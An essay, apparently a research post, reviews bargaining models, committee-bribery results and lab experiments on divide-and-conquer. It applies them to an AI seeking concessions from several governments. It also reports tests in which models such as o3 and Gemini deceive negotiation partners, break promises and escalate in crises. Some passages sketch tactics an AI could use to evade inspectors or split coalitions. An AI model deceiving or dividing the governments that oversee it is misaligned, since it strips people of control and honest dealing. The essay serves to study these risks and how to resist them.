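A ruler who lives on what he takes from his subjects also has a reason not to divide them too deeply. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, describes a model by Brenton Kenkel in which a conqueror demands tribute from several groups. Fighting among the groups destroys wealth that the conqueror could have taken, so turning them against each other may leave the conqueror with less. An AI that mainly wanted to avoid being switched off would have less reason to avoid causing such fights, unless they threatened its data centres and power supply.

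## Models of agreements among the parties

In the models so far, the single agent profits because the parties cannot make binding commitments to one another. Che and Spier prove that with any one of three arrangements, the plaintiffs in their model could get as much as a negotiator acting for all of them could. The plaintiffs can agree to settle only if all of them do, promise to reject unequal offers, or pay one another to hold out. In the earlier example, they would then get the full 60.

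The three governments could try the same arrangements. The agent again needs two permissions, which would be worth *V* to it and would leave each government 10 worse off.

### Unanimity, equal terms and side payments

Under a unanimity rule, the governments' permission counts only if all three give it. Each can then avoid a loss of 10 by refusing, so each wants at least 10 to agree. The agent has to pay 30 in total, so it does not go ahead when *V* is 25. Without the rule, two token payments would be enough. If *V* were 40, the agent would pay the 30 and go ahead, and no government would lose.

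Governments could aim higher by committing to a minimum before hearing any offer. If *V* were 40, they might resolve to accept nothing under 39. Che and Spier mention a similar strategy for their plaintiffs but expect it to be open to renegotiation. If the agent offered 31 and wouldn't move, the governments would gain by giving in.

A promise to refuse unequal offers works if the agent makes all its offers at once. The agent can then no longer pay A and B in full and C nothing. If it offers every government the same amount, less than 10, governments that can talk to each other will make sure that at least two refuse. If it offers each government just over 10, it pays just over 30 in total.

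The promise may be worthless if the agent approaches the parties in turn. In Che and Spier's model, neither of two plaintiffs can afford to sue alone, and the defendant asks the first to settle for nothing. If the first accepts, the defendant can offer the second nothing as well without breaking the promise. If the first refuses, there is no accepted offer to match, so the defendant can pay the second in full and leave the first without a viable case. The first plaintiff expects this and settles for nothing.

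The three governments would have similar trouble at a *V* of 25 if the agent could satisfy the rule by topping up earlier payments. Suppose A has signed for a token payment and B refuses one. The agent can then pay C just over 10 and raise A's payment to match, for a total of about 20. B foresees this and accepts a token payment, and so does A. If the governments banned top-ups, the agent would have to pay two of them in full from the start.

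The parties can defeat the agent's unequal offers by making side payments to each other. Suppose the agent offers A and B just over 10 each and C nothing. A and B barely gain by signing, while C would lose 10, so C can pay A a small sum to refuse. If all three can bargain like this before they answer, the agent must pay at least 30, their total loss, to get its permissions.

They could also agree in advance to split equally whatever the agent pays, much like the Aboriginal groups who shared every gift. Each government would then end up with a third of the total, less 10 if the data centres went ahead, no matter which of them had signed. All three would want the same outcome, so the agent could not divide them even by approaching them in turn. However, an equal split works only because they all stand to lose the same amount. If their losses differed, they would have to share the payments in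 proportion to those losses, and each government would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

### Buying a majority

Suppose the governments decide by majority vote instead, so that two yes votes give permission for all three. This is also a joint decision, but the agent can buy it for almost nothing. It promises 11 to any government whose yes vote is decisive and 0.01 to any other government that votes yes. The table shows how one government fares.

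| | Both others vote no | One other votes yes | Both others vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It votes yes** | 0.01 | 1 | −9.99 |
| **It votes no** | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Each government does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the agent pays 0.03 for a decision that costs the governments 30.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost in this way if the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others. In the 2004 version of the paper, a property developer makes the same kind of promise to three neighbours who jointly own a green area. The method works for any committee size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Talking to each other doesn't protect the members, because a member who has promised to vote no still does better by voting yes. The offers can even be secret,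 since no member needs to know what the others have been promised.

The agent must be able to pay the large bribes, even though it never expects to, as Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) point out in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*. In this example it would owe 22 if exactly two governments voted yes. Governments that knew it had only 12 to spend would have good reason to doubt its promise.

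*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes the same trick in blockchain voting and credits it to Andrew Miller. Users vote on whether a statement is true, and those who vote with the majority get a reward. An attacker promises to pay slightly more than the reward to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the true answer wins. Everyone then does best to vote for the false answer, so it wins and the attacker owes nothing. The voters might try to collect both the reward and the bribes by having 51% vote for the truth and 49% against it. But if the bribe is high enough, each of the 51% would rather join the 49%, and the plan fails. Buterin adds that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has the same weakness in theory but has survived in practice, perhaps because enough people are altruistic to make attackers unsure of success.

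A bribe can be tiny even when it depends only on how the recipient votes. *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) gives an example in which each of five legislators loses 10 if a bill passes, and 5 by voting for it if it fails. A lobbyist values the bill at 14. If the legislators all expect the bill to fail, each wants 5 to vote for it, and the three bribes needed would cost 15, more than the bill is worth to the lobbyist. But if they all expect it to pass, each expects to lose 10 anyway and will vote yes for a tiny bribe.

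Legislators who can talk to each other can agree to refuse, and none then has a reason to break the agreement. Talking no longer helps if the lobbyist values the bill at 80, because everyone knows that the lobbyist could afford the 15. They all expect the bill to pass and again vote yes for almost nothing. An autocrat who stood to lose 50, as much as the five legislators combined, would refuse to pass the bill for 14 and would demand at least 50 from the lobbyist who valued it at 80.

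Governments facing simple bribes from an agent with little to spend may therefore need only a chance to talk to each other, while those facing promises tied to decisive votes need an agreement they can enforce. Rasmusen and Ramseyer suggest that legislators can hand their votes to a party leader who bargains for all of them, though the leader may be tempted to keep the proceeds. Legislators can also ban bribery, and they lose little by doing so if the bribes would have been trivial.

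In the model by Louis-Sidois and Musolff, a majority is fairly cheap to buy even though the agent cannot reward decisive votes differently and the members always settle on the stable outcome they like best. Suppose there are three governments, each with a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and known only to itself. If the agent bribes two of them, it has to offer each 10 to be sure of winning. If it publicly offers all three the same bribe, about 3 each is enough, or 9 in total, because each government then thinks its own vote is less likely to be decisive. If the offers were private, the agent would have to pay 20, since no government could tell whether it had made a third offer. Under unanimity, it would have to pay 30.

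Large committees can be cheap to buy when members vote one after another. If losses are spread in the same way, an agent could buy a committee of 300 that needs 200 votes for about three times the largest loss any single member could face.

### Secret ballots

If the three governments vote in secret and announce only the result, the agent cannot tell which votes were decisive and can pay only for the result. Dal Bó shows that the agent must then promise two of the three just over 10 each, so the price rises from 0.03 to about 20, as much as it would pay for separate permissions if it made all its offers publicly and at once. Secrecy helps only with a joint vote, because the agent will see which governments have granted separate permissions.

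Publishing the count can reveal how each party voted. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, study votes weighted by how much each voter owns, which are common in organisations run through blockchains. Governments might also weight their votes, to give great powers more say. Suppose the three governments had 4, 3 and 2 votes. Every possible total would then reveal who had voted for what. A result of seven to two, for instance, would mean that the government with 2 votes had been outvoted. Breckenridge and colleagues tested 3,844 past votes in 31 organisations and found that the totals alone would have exposed a significant share of individual choices.

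Announcing only the winner makes bribery most expensive, but it hides the margin and the turnout, which people want to know before they trust a result. As a compromise, Breckenridge and colleagues add random noise to the published totals without changing the winner. This made bribery about four times as expensive in votes where changing the outcome required at least five voters to switch. In most real votes, the benefit was limited because a few voters held a very large share of the voting power. A council dominated by two or three great powers would probably have the same problem.

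Secrecy also hides a government's vote from its own citizens. Suppose citizens would punish a government for publicly voting yes, and the government would lose 2 as a result. The agent would have to add just over 2 to each of its three promises and would pay about 6, still much less than the 20 it would pay under a secret ballot. But if each government would lose 8, the agent would pay about 24 under a public vote, and secrecy would make bribery cheaper. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless pressure from citizens is both strong and well informed. An agent could also weaken that pressure by promising benefits to the citizens.

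### What the rules cost

Unanimity gives every government a chance to hold out for more. If *V* is 40, 10 is left to share after the governments have covered their losses. But if each insists on receiving 15, their demands total 45, and a deal that could have benefited everyone falls through.

A unanimity rule also lets the agent block a change by winning over just one government. Suppose all three governments must agree to close existing data centres, and each would gain 10 from closing them. The agent can keep them open by paying one government just over 10. Because a unanimity rule protects whatever is already in place, governments would want it for giving an AI new powers but not for taking powers away.

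Dal Bó considers a committee that normally decides by majority but can vote secretly to switch to unanimity before it considers a proposal. If any one of the three governments can force the switch, the agent has to pay all three the full 30. If the switch needs all three votes, the agent can pay one government just over 10 to block it and then win the majority vote at no further cost. Letting any member force the switch amounts to giving every member a veto, which Dal Bó thinks would make a real committee quite ineffective.

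Parties that bargain as one may also miss good deals when the agent doesn't know what they would accept. Suppose two plaintiffs each have a claim worth 55 or, 10% of the time, 95, and the defendant cannot tell which. A trial would cost the plaintiffs 100 between them and the defendant 20. By Che and Spier's formulas, if the plaintiffs act together, the defendant's best offer is one they will accept only if both claims are small, and 19% of cases go to trial, compared with 1% if they decide separately. The plaintiffs still gain by acting together, ending up with 18 on average instead of about 6, but the two sides spend far more on trials. A bloc of governments might likewise turn down an AI's medicines because the AI misjudged what the bloc would pay.

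### Why majorities come apart

Suppose the agent offers the governments computing power worth 30 and lets any two of them decide how to divide it. *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), another essay by Buterin, describes how such a game can proceed. Each row of the table shows a division that two governments prefer to the previous one.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
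| **2** | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **3** | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| **4** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

This can go on forever because no division is safe. In a safe division, every pair of governments would have 30 between them, since a pair with less could do better by taking the whole prize. The three pairs' totals would then add up to 90. That sum counts each government twice, so the governments would need 45 in total, and there is only 30. Game theorists call the set of safe divisions the *core*, and in this game the core is empty.

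An agent could therefore unsettle an alliance just by offering a prize that a majority could seize, without lying to or threatening anyone. The earlier example in which two states kept paying each other to refuse a technology was unstable for a similar reason. But an alliance can survive even when the core is empty. If the governments start with 10 each, two deserters can gain only 10 between them by excluding the third, so a penalty of more than 5 on each deserter would keep the alliance together. Requiring unanimity would also work, because no pair could take anything without the third's consent.

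### Detection, penalties and reasons to join

Governments that agree to refuse an AI's proposal need a way to detect side deals, and a vote alone won't reveal one. *Coordination, Good and Bad* gives the example of a seller who charges $8.75 for a product. The seller may belong to a price-fixing ring or may just have high costs. Similarly, a government may vote yes because it made a side deal or because it believes in the proposal, so inspectors would have to find the payment or promise behind the vote. Rewards for whistleblowers can help, but if the AI dealt with only one or two officials in each country, few people could report it.

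The expected penalty for taking a bribe must exceed the bribe. If inspectors find half of all side deals, a fine of 20 deters bribes of up to 10. Since it is hard to collect a fine from a sovereign state, it may be better to collect a deposit in advance. Buterin describes a scheme by Paul Sztorc in which voters put down large deposits, and those in the minority lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is. A bribe then has to exceed the deposit, not just the reward for one vote. Penalties after the fact are also possible. When a hostile group took over the Steem blockchain, its opponents set up a copy called Hive and deleted most of the coins the group had used to vote for the takeover.

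Instead of penalizing a government for accepting the agent's offer, the other governments can get it to refuse by paying it what it would give up. But this could encourage governments to seek offers from the agent just to be paid for turning them down.

Governments also need a reason to join an agreement. Suppose A and B agree to respond to the agent jointly, and C stays out. Together A and B demand at least 20. When *V* is 12, the agent can't meet that demand, so C is safe without joining and has no reason to help pay for inspectors or put down a deposit. When *V* is 25, the agent can afford to pay A and B their 20, and C loses 10. C would then want to join, but A and B may prefer to keep it out, because they could bargain with the agent for nearly 25, a gain of almost 5. C could get in by paying them a total of 5, half of what it would lose by staying out.

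## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the models so far assume that each party cares only about its own payoff, so it never turns down a good offer in order to help someone else. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play two kinds of game. In one, based on Weingast's model, a ruler robs one group and shares the proceeds with another. In the other, based on the theory of naked exclusion, a seller pays customers not to buy from a rival.

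### A leader, a victim and a beneficiary

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, studied a game with one leader and two other players. If the leader leaves them alone, the leader gets 6 and they get 8 each. If the leader robs one of them, the victim loses 6. Of that, 3 is wasted, the leader keeps 2, and the other player, the beneficiary, gets 1. The victim and the beneficiary then choose separately whether to resist. Resisting costs 1 and succeeds only if both players resist. The table shows what each player ends up with after a theft.

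| | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither resists** | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| **Only the victim resists** | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **Only the beneficiary resists** | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| **Both resist** | 0 | 7 | 7 |

As in Weingast's model, a beneficiary who cares only about money gives in, and so does a victim who expects this. In theory, letting the two exchange promises first shouldn't help, since the beneficiary would have no reason to keep a promise to resist.

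Promises did help in the experiment. Students played the game for 50 rounds, with new partners each time. When the two players could not communicate, leaders left them alone only 7% of the time. When the players could tell each other whether they intended to resist, that share rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether they sent their messages before or after the leader's choice. If leaders could see the messages, the players changed what they sent, and the leaders used the messages to decide whom to rob. Rigdon and Smith repeated the experiment in 2010 and also found that communication reduced theft.

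Most leaders still had good reason to rob someone. A leader earns 6 by leaving both players alone. Robbing one of them earns 8 if it succeeds and nothing if both players resist, so it earns more on average as long as the chance of joint resistance is below 25%. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) found that both players resisted 7% of these thefts when they could not communicate and 15% when they could.

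Leaders could also rob both players at once and end up with 12. This leaves each victim with 2, whereas each would have 7 if both resisted. It therefore makes sense for a victim to resist if there is more than a 17% chance that the other will. Across all versions of the game, players defeated 69% of attempts to rob both of them in the first ten rounds. Leaders learned from this, and in later rounds more than 95% of their thefts had a single victim. The students discovered divide and conquer for themselves, which is some of the best evidence that the basic idea of Weingast's model is right.

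The model is less accurate about the beneficiaries, some of whom gave up money to stop a theft from someone else. Cason and Mui attribute this to some people's dislike of seeing a leader profit from theft. After a theft, beneficiaries who feel this way are in a stag hunt, because they want to resist if the victim does too. But nobody can tell in advance which beneficiaries they are, and even two willing players may fail to coordinate.

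### Playing with the same partners

Weingast had argued that people who expect to meet again can deter a ruler by agreeing, in effect, to defend each other. With the payoffs above, this can work if the players value the next round at more than 25% of the current one. Cason and Mui recruited another 378 people and this time kept the groups together. Some groups played 50 rounds and others played 8. In a third version, an experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and broke up the groups when it came up 8, so there was always an 87.5% chance of another round. In some sessions, the two players could privately signal whether they intended to resist.

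The table shows how often leaders robbed someone, and how often both players resisted when there was a single victim. It leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning the game.

| | Theft, no messages | Theft, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New partners each round** | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| **Same partners for 50 rounds** | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
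| **Same partners for 8 rounds** | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| **Same partners until the die showed 8** | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

Without messages, repeating the game was a weak defence against theft. In the version with the die, the chance of another round was far above what Weingast's condition requires, yet theft was only slightly less common than among strangers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Messages reduced theft in every version. The averages are rough because each comes from only six or eight sessions, and results varied a lot between sessions. In the 50-round version with messages, leaders robbed someone 10% of the time in one session and 94% in another.

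Repetition helps less than Weingast expected because it also lets the leader punish resistance. Suppose the beneficiary resists, and the leader robs that player in every later round. If the other player won't help, the former beneficiary gets 2 a round instead of 9. In the version with the die, a group can expect seven more rounds on average, so the loss comes to 49. At best, the leader stops stealing altogether, but then the beneficiary gets only 8 a round. To take this risk, a beneficiary would have to care about more than money and believe that the other player did too.

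Leaders did punish beneficiaries in this way. Cason and Mui looked at the 8-round games in which the leader robbed someone in at least six rounds. In nine of them, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round, and the leader turned on that player in eight of those nine games. In another thirteen, both players resisted in the first round, and the leader turned on the beneficiary in ten of them.

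But resistance by beneficiaries also seems to have been the main way to stop a leader. In 30 of the 8-round games, the leader tried robbing one player but then left both alone for at least half of the rounds, including the last. A beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those games. Beneficiaries were most likely to resist early on. In the 8-round and die versions with messages, both players resisted 26% and 33% of thefts, respectively, in the first three rounds, but only 11% and 16% later. By then some leaders had stopped stealing, and many players whose leaders still stole had given up resisting.

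To test whether fear of punishment kept beneficiaries from resisting, Cason and Mui ran six more sessions of the 8-round game without messages. They shuffled the two players' labels every round, so the leader could see that a beneficiary had resisted but could not identify that person in the next round. Resistance by beneficiaries rose from 13% to 30%, and joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%. At that rate, a leader does about as well in a single round by leaving both players alone as by robbing one.

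A secret ballot would protect governments in a similar way and make their votes harder to buy. It would not protect them when they do something anyone can observe, such as cutting off the power to an AI's data centres. A government that did this alone would take the same risk as the beneficiaries whose leader could identify them.

### Promises and conversation

In the repeated games, each player saw what the leader had done and then sent the other a message saying only which of the two choices they intended to make. The leader could not see these messages. The following results are for thefts from a single victim, combined across all four versions with messages.

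| Who signalled an intention to resist | Number of thefts | Both resisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 461 | 0% |
| **Only the victim** | 1,107 | 2% |
| **Only the beneficiary** | 173 | 19% |
| **Both** | 571 | 59% |

A victim's message is not very informative, because every victim would like the beneficiary to help. The beneficiary's message is more informative, because only a beneficiary who wants the theft to fail has a reason to encourage the victim. About a third of the time, beneficiaries signalled that they would resist. When both players signalled this, the victim's odds were much better than the 17% needed to make resistance worthwhile. The messages also made players less likely to resist alone, and they were a better predictor of players' actions than past behaviour was.

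This suggests that governments can learn most from the statements of the government with the best offer from the AI. They learn little when the government with the worst offer calls for unity.

Free conversation worked much better than these simple signals. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, let players write whatever they liked to each other, and joint resistance rose from 15% to 58%. At that rate, a leader who robs one player earns about 3.4 on average, compared with 6 for leaving both alone. Of these experiments, this one has the strongest result in favour of the parties, and the players achieved it without contracts, deposits or penalties.

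Governments probably could not rely on such conversations if they faced a superintelligent system, which might be able to read them. In the 2007 experiment, even students used the messages to pick their victims when they could see them. Cason and Mui suggest that this is why real leaders want to monitor what their subjects say to one another, and cite a Chinese rule that made microblog users register under their real names. They also think leaders have a reason to discourage nonpolitical clubs and gatherings, since people who meet regularly find out whom they can count on.

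### Paying buyers to exclude a rival

Most of the exclusion experiments had two buyers, and the rival could enter the market only if both refused to sign.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, varied whether the seller could make unequal offers and whether the buyers could communicate. Unequal offers made exclusion more likely when the buyers could communicate. According to *Naked exclusion in the lab*, they had no such effect when the buyers couldn't. The buyers often failed to coordinate even when the seller had to offer them both the same amount. Landeo's (2015) survey of these experiments, *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, concludes that exclusion may be "surprisingly easy" for a seller.

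When the seller had to treat both buyers alike, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. In an earlier version of their paper, Landeo and Spier report that sellers used divide-and-conquer offers more often when buyers could talk. This makes sense, because a seller doesn't need to pay extra to divide buyers who already distrust each other. An AI that offered every government the same poor terms might therefore be counting on them not to cooperate. If it began offering some of them much better terms, that could be a sign that they had started cooperating.

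In another comparison, buyers knew that their offers came from a computer, which repeated offers that human sellers had made in earlier sessions. These buyers signed less often than buyers who received such offers from a person. Landeo thinks that buyers who consider an offer fair may feel they owe something to the person who made it. They may have felt no such obligation to a computer that only repeated old offers. It is hard to predict how people would react to an AI that negotiated for itself, but this result suggests that such an AI would benefit from seeming like a person who was treating them well.

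*Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) added a fourth player as the rival, who made no decisions and earned money only if both buyers refused. Buyers were still more likely to sign when the seller was human. But when the rival could write to the buyers after they had seen the seller's offers, exclusion became less common and sellers offered more, even though the rival could only explain what was at stake. Countries that an AI had not approached, but that would suffer from its deals, could likewise explain the stakes to governments that were still deciding.

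*An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) varied the number of buyers and required sellers to make every buyer the same offer. The number of buyers had no significant effect on how often they were excluded from dealing with the seller's rival. Exclusion was less common when the seller needed signatures from a larger share of the buyers, and when the buyers could communicate. The effect of the required share agrees with the models, in which the agent gains from not needing every party's agreement. The result for group size is more surprising, because trust should be harder to maintain in a larger stag hunt. If both results hold for governments, they would gain more from requiring an AI to get nearly everyone's consent than from keeping the group small.

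### Approaching buyers in turn

In the models, the cheapest way to exclude a rival is to approach buyers one after another. *Naked exclusion in the lab* tested this with 198 students in Copenhagen. Each of two buyers got 500 points if the rival entered and 165 if it didn't, plus any payment the buyer had accepted for signing an exclusive contract. The seller got 500 points, less the payments, if at least one buyer signed, and 50 if neither did. The seller could therefore gain by compensating one buyer for the full loss of 335 points, but not by compensating both.

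| How the seller made offers | Rival excluded | Average cost when excluded | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The same offer to both** | 53% | 286 | 143 |
| **Different offers, at the same time** | 59% | 254 | 166 |
| **One after another, first offer public** | 81% | 248 | 214 |
| **One after another, first offer secret** | 74% | 261 | 194 |

In theory, a seller who can make unequal offers should always succeed, and one who makes them in turn should pay at most 1 point. Approaching buyers in turn did work better, as predicted. But unequal simultaneous offers were not significantly more effective than equal ones, and sellers who approached buyers in turn paid about 250 points.

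The main reason is that the first buyer would not accept a small offer. No buyer accepted a first offer of 35 points or less in the public version, and only 4% did in the secret one. Pride may explain some of these refusals, since people in other experiments turn down small offers that seem unfair, but refusing also made financial sense. In the public version, the second buyer accepted only 51% of the time after the first had refused, so refusing gave the first buyer a 49% chance of gaining 335 points, worth 164 points on average. In the secret version, refusing was worth about 191. The sellers' average first offers, 182 and 186 points, were close to these amounts.

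Some second buyers refused because the sellers offered them too little. About 40% of the offers to them at this stage were for 335 points or less, a mistake that a more capable seller would not have made. But even when the offer was above 335, and accepting it was certain to leave the buyer better off, second buyers refused 25% of the time in the public version and 30% in the secret one. If a more capable seller faced the same 25% refusal rate in the public version, the first buyer could still hold out for about 84 points.

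In the model of three governments, A could likewise demand a real payment if it thought another government might refuse no matter how much it was offered. The experiment suggests that such refusals are common enough to matter, at least among students, and that people take them into account. In the published version of the study, the theory fits the data much better once it allows for buyers to be more likely to accept larger payments.

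The second buyer usually gave up very little by refusing a good offer. When sellers succeeded at this stage, they paid on average 346 to 350 points, so accepting left the buyer only 11 to 15 points ahead, worth at most about 4 euro cents. Refusing gave the first buyer another 335 points and left the seller about 100 points worse off.

Dividing the buyers openly was also a poor strategy when the seller made both offers at once. In 27% of cases, the seller offered one buyer more than 335 points and the other almost nothing, which is the best strategy in theory. These sellers earned 119 points on average, while those who did anything else earned 183. Sellers who made two moderate offers, between 36 and 235 points each, earned 208. Buyers turned down 29% of the offers above 335, and sellers who relied on the buyers' doubts about each other had less to pay. A superintelligent agent that knew this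 might treat governments roughly equally, in which case inspectors looking for one suspiciously generous deal would not find it.

The evidence on secret offers is mixed. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival at a profit. In Copenhagen, hiding the first offer from the second buyer made no significant difference. In another version with simultaneous offers, neither buyer could see the other's offer. Exclusion was about as common there as when offers were public, and it cost sellers less than when they had to make equal offers. This supports Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's point that secrecy does not stop a seller from excluding a rival cheaply when the buyers expect each other to sign.

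Earlier experience may also matter. Boone, Müller and Suetens (2009), the same team, had everyone first play the game in which the seller must make equal offers. When the seller then approached buyers in turn, exclusion increased only if the first offer was secret. They suggest that buyers who had done fairly well in the first game expected to do so again and were harder to divide. Governments that had already cooperated successfully on something else might have the same advantage.

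### From students to governments

The students played for small sums. Cason and Mui's players at Purdue University typically earned between $25 and $40 for about 50 rounds, so a beneficiary who helped to stop a theft gave up roughly 20 cents. Giving up 20 cents to help someone else is easier than turning down a cure for a disease or a military advantage. A government also answers to its own citizens, who may not want it to make sacrifices for another country.

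However, a government might have a stronger reason to resist than these beneficiaries had. The game's rules never let a leader grow stronger, and a beneficiary who gave in could expect to keep getting 9. A government that expected to be an AI's next target would resist out of self-interest, like the bystander in the model by Che, Huang and Lim.

The experiments also gave the two players or buyers very few ways to protect themselves. They could not sign a binding agreement, share the payments or fine someone who broke a promise, which are the remedies suggested in the models. They therefore probably achieved less by talking than governments could with a treaty, if the governments managed to agree on one.

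The leaders and sellers were students too, with no more experience or information than the people they were trying to divide. They made obvious mistakes, such as offering too little to a buyer whose signature they badly needed. They also had few moves. Cason and Mui's leader could decide whom to rob but not how much to share, and could not talk to the other players, lie to them or turn them against each other. If the leader had been able to give the beneficiary 2 instead of 1, a successful theft would have left the leader with 7, still more than the 6 from leaving both players alone. The beneficiary would then have lost 3 instead of 2 by helping the victim.

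## Tests of AI models as negotiators and persuaders

Other researchers have put AI models instead of students into games with several parties, or measured how well AI models change people's minds. Most of these tests cover one skill at a time. In most of the games, the AI is one player among equals, whereas the single agent in the theoretical bargaining models is an outsider with something to offer.

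### Private deals on a small map

In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people bargain directly with AI models in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret pair of regions to conquer, and the first to hold both wins. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation with one other player and agree on anything, such as a truce or a gift of troops, but nothing enforces these deals. Players see only the territories they own or border, so they can rarely be sure who is about to win, which makes it hard to unite against the leader.

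Forty students and faculty members played 82 games in total, each against three AI models. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with an AI model in place of the human. The table compares the humans with the average of six models and with the best one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Humans | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won** | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
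| **Deals accepted without a counteroffer** | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| **Promises to send troops, per deal** | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| **Agreements kept** | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| **Negotiations with a deceptive message** | unknown | 20% | 31% |

Four equally good players would each win 25% of the time. The humans did much better than the average model, and there was no significant difference between them and Gemini. The humans bargained harder and gave away less.

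The deception figures come from the models' private reasoning, so there are none for humans. Gemini deceived others in nearly a third of its negotiations, yet it kept more of its agreements than the humans did. A player can lie about its aims and still do what it agreed to do. Governments that judged an AI only by whether it kept its agreements might therefore consider a deceptive one an excellent partner.

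O'Neill and colleagues also changed how the average agent could negotiate, using a larger set of starting positions. The agent won 22.2% of its games when it negotiated normally, 12.3% when it could not negotiate at all, and 16.7% when it was told to deal with only one partner, though this last drop could be due to chance. The drop to 12.3% suggests that an AI could do a lot of damage to one government by persuading the others to stop dealing with it.

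Telling the agent to lie when necessary raised its use of deception from 21% to 83% of its negotiations, and its win rate to 32.7%. Telling it to demand better terms worked almost as well. These gains came against other AI models, which closed a deal in about 94% of their negotiations, and people might be harder to exploit.

### False alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a better test of long-running alliances. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe before the First World War, and the first to hold 18 wins. The game involves no luck, and a power often needs an ally's support to take a defended position. In 2025, the technology newsletter Every ran *AI Diplomacy*, in which 18 AI models played against one another, seven at a time. Before each move, a model could send up to five private or public messages.

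OpenAI's o3 was especially good at deceiving several players at once. According to Every (2025), it played Italy in one game and told different players different false stories for more than 40 game years. It told Germany they were allies while secretly arranging Germany's defeat. When Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked likely to win, o3 led a coalition to stop it while secretly protecting it from elimination, then changed course and won the game.

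A surviving Germany probably helped o3 by giving the coalition someone else to worry about. This is close to Simmel's third party who profits from a quarrel, except that o3 was also keeping the quarrel going. The story comes from the organisers' highlights of dozens of games, so it is evidence that a 2025 model could do this, but not of how often the tactic would succeed. Anthropic's Claude models, by contrast, kept trying to cooperate even when this meant certain defeat.

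Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) tested models more systematically in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. The model under test played France in 20 games against six copies of one small model. After each round of talks, the players rated their relations with each other on a scale from enemy to ally. Relations with a player usually worsened as its army grew, which is a useful reaction if the other powers need to contain it. But o3 stayed on good terms with them even when it had a large army.

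These friendships may have hurt o3's performance. When nobody could send messages, o3 beat another strong model, Kimi K2, by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, territory and victory. With messages, the gap was 0.65 points and could have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

They also tracked the promises of four models, using another AI model as the judge. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, sometimes by failing to act. They broke about 60% to 78% of promises to join an attack or support another power's units, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral, which usually required the least sacrifice.

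In a separate experiment, every other power began by treating Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over using a method the researchers chose. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoned arguments or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best arguments, honest or dishonest, and improved relations more than twice as much. All the targets were copies of one small model, so this is poor evidence about people. The result matters more for governments that rely on AI advisers, because a persuasive AI could target a government's weak adviser instead of its officials.

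### Reputations and threats

Shulman's AI wins trust by starting with something whose benefits a government can check. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes how one model used a similar approach in simulated nuclear crises. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three leading models play 21 two-player games against one another. Each side could announce one action and then take another.

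When little was at stake, Claude almost always did what it had announced. Once the conflict became more serious, it regularly went further than it had said, and its opponents were slow to notice. GPT-5.2 was passive in games without a deadline, but under a deadline it sometimes launched a sudden nuclear attack. Governments that tested an AI on small tasks first, like those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, might therefore learn little about how it would behave when more was at stake.

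The models also tended not to back down under pressure. When one used battlefield nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. If governments' AI advisers behaved like this, a single agent would find it harder to extract payments by threats, but war would be more likely if the agent was willing to carry them out. Each game had only two sides, so Payne's results don't show whether a threat could split an alliance.

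### Recognising a saboteur

A coalition may include a member who is secretly working against it, such as a government that has made a side deal with the AI. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built around this problem. Five AI agents represent organisations negotiating over a project, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly tries to make the talks fail while disguising its objections as ordinary bargaining. The same five agents take part in 20 different negotiations and update their trust scores for one another after each one.

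By the fifth negotiation, the honest agents could usually identify the saboteur, giving it the lowest score in more than 80% of their assessments with each of three scoring methods. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. The talks still failed 47% to 65% of the time, although every negotiation had a possible deal that was acceptable to all four honest agents and that they could have passed without the saboteur.

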